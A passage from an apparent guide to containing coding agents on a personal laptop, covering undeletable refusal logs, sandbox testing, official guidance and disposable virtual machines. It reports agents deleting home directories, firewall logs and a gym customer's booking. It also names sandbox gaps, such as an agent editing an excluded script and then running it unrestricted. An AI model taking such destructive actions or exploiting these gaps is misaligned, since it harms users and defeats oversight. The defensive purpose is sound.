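The log also has to be stored where the agent can't delete it. Codex keeps its session transcripts in the home directory, where an unsandboxed `rm -rf ~/` would delete them with everything else, and Guillemot lost his session logs that way. A hook can instead use the standard `logger` command to send each refusal to the system journal, which an ordinary account can add to but can't delete.

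### Testing on disposable files

Ana should test the setup before she relies on it. She can make a folder of dummy files in her home directory, link to it from a dummy project, and have the agent try to delete the files directly and through the link. She can also try to change a dummy immutable file and destroy a dummy snapshot from the agent's account. For the cloud, Amazon's `aws ec2 delete-volume --dry-run` reports whether a credential has permission to delete a volume, but leaves the volume in place.

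To test the sandbox, Ana can ask Claude to create a file outside the permitted folders with `touch`, as Anthropic suggests. If she types the command herself at Claude Code's `!` prompt, it usually runs outside the sandbox and so doesn't test it. Codex's `codex sandbox` command runs any command under its sandbox, which is more repeatable because no model is involved.

She should also run the project's normal build, since users soon turn off a sandbox that breaks their builds. She should repeat the tests after updates. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, for example, a project could override Ana's personal ban on unsandboxed retries.

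### What official guidance recommends

The closest official guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US (including CISA, its cybersecurity agency), the UK, Canada and New Zealand. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install updates. A malicious insider also asks it to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The table compares some of the advice with Ana's setup.

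| Advice | Ana's setup |
|---|---|
| The operator decides when an action needs approval, not the agent | follows it, because the sandbox sets the limit |
| A person approves the deletion of critical records | follows it for photos and packages, but project files rely on undo |
| Extra rights expire when the job is done | follows it for folders and photos, but saved rules stay |
| The agent can't write to logs | partly, because the agent can add entries but not delete them |
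| The agent stops and asks when uncertain | depends on the model |

The guidance is stricter in saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice in August, after an agent removed another customer from a gym's waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. Many programmers already use agents for riskier work. For them, the advice to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency is more useful.

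US guidance has focused on other problems. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. (US agencies now use "super intelligence" as their official term for AI.) Its advice to verify containment before restarting an agent after an incident would also suit Ana. NIST's November draft (2026) covers attacks on agents, so it probably won't help much with an unquoted `~`. The security controls NIST proposed in 2025 for single-agent and multi-agent systems may eventually be more relevant.

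Codex checks whether a folder is under version control, and OpenAI recommends starting in read-only mode if it isn't. This is a sensible default because Git couldn't restore anything the agent damaged there.

### The case for a disposable virtual machine

The seven steps take about three hours, and Ana has to maintain the result. The sandbox will also break some of her tools. Anthropic lists Docker as incompatible. Most database programs can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to an approved address, and on Linux a sandboxed command can't directly reach a test server that Ana started outside it. The usual fix is to run the tool outside the sandbox with her full access. If a tool excluded this way is a script in the project, the agent can edit it and then run it without restrictions.

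A virtual machine avoids most of this. Ana creates one, downloads a copy of the project into it and gives the agent full control, including root. Her photos and SSH keys aren't on it. If the agent deletes the home directory, follows a bad link or removes a package, she deletes the machine and makes another. She loses only the work that hasn't been copied out of the machine, so she needs to copy it out often.

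If Ana shares her home directory with the virtual machine, she undoes the separation and exposes the same files again, much as The Mythic Society's Windows drives were exposed to its Linux system. A cloud credential is as dangerous inside the virtual machine as outside it. OpenAI similarly warns that a malicious project can steal anything inside a development container, including Codex's own login. Ana should also run the agent's code inside the virtual machine, not on her laptop.

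The virtual machine is the better choice when a project builds from a fresh download and the agent needs none of Ana's other files, which is true of a lot of ordinary programming. It is especially suitable if the project needs Docker or the agent works unattended. Ana would still need steps 4 and 7, and step 6 for any cloud work, but could skip the rest.

A separate machine is the wrong choice when the task concerns the laptop itself. An agent can't sort Ana's photos, free space on her disk or repair her settings from a machine that contains none of them. Copying the project may also be impractical if it uses a very large dataset or special hardware. For those tasks she needs the sandbox and the snapshots, and she should give the agent access only to the folder it is working on.
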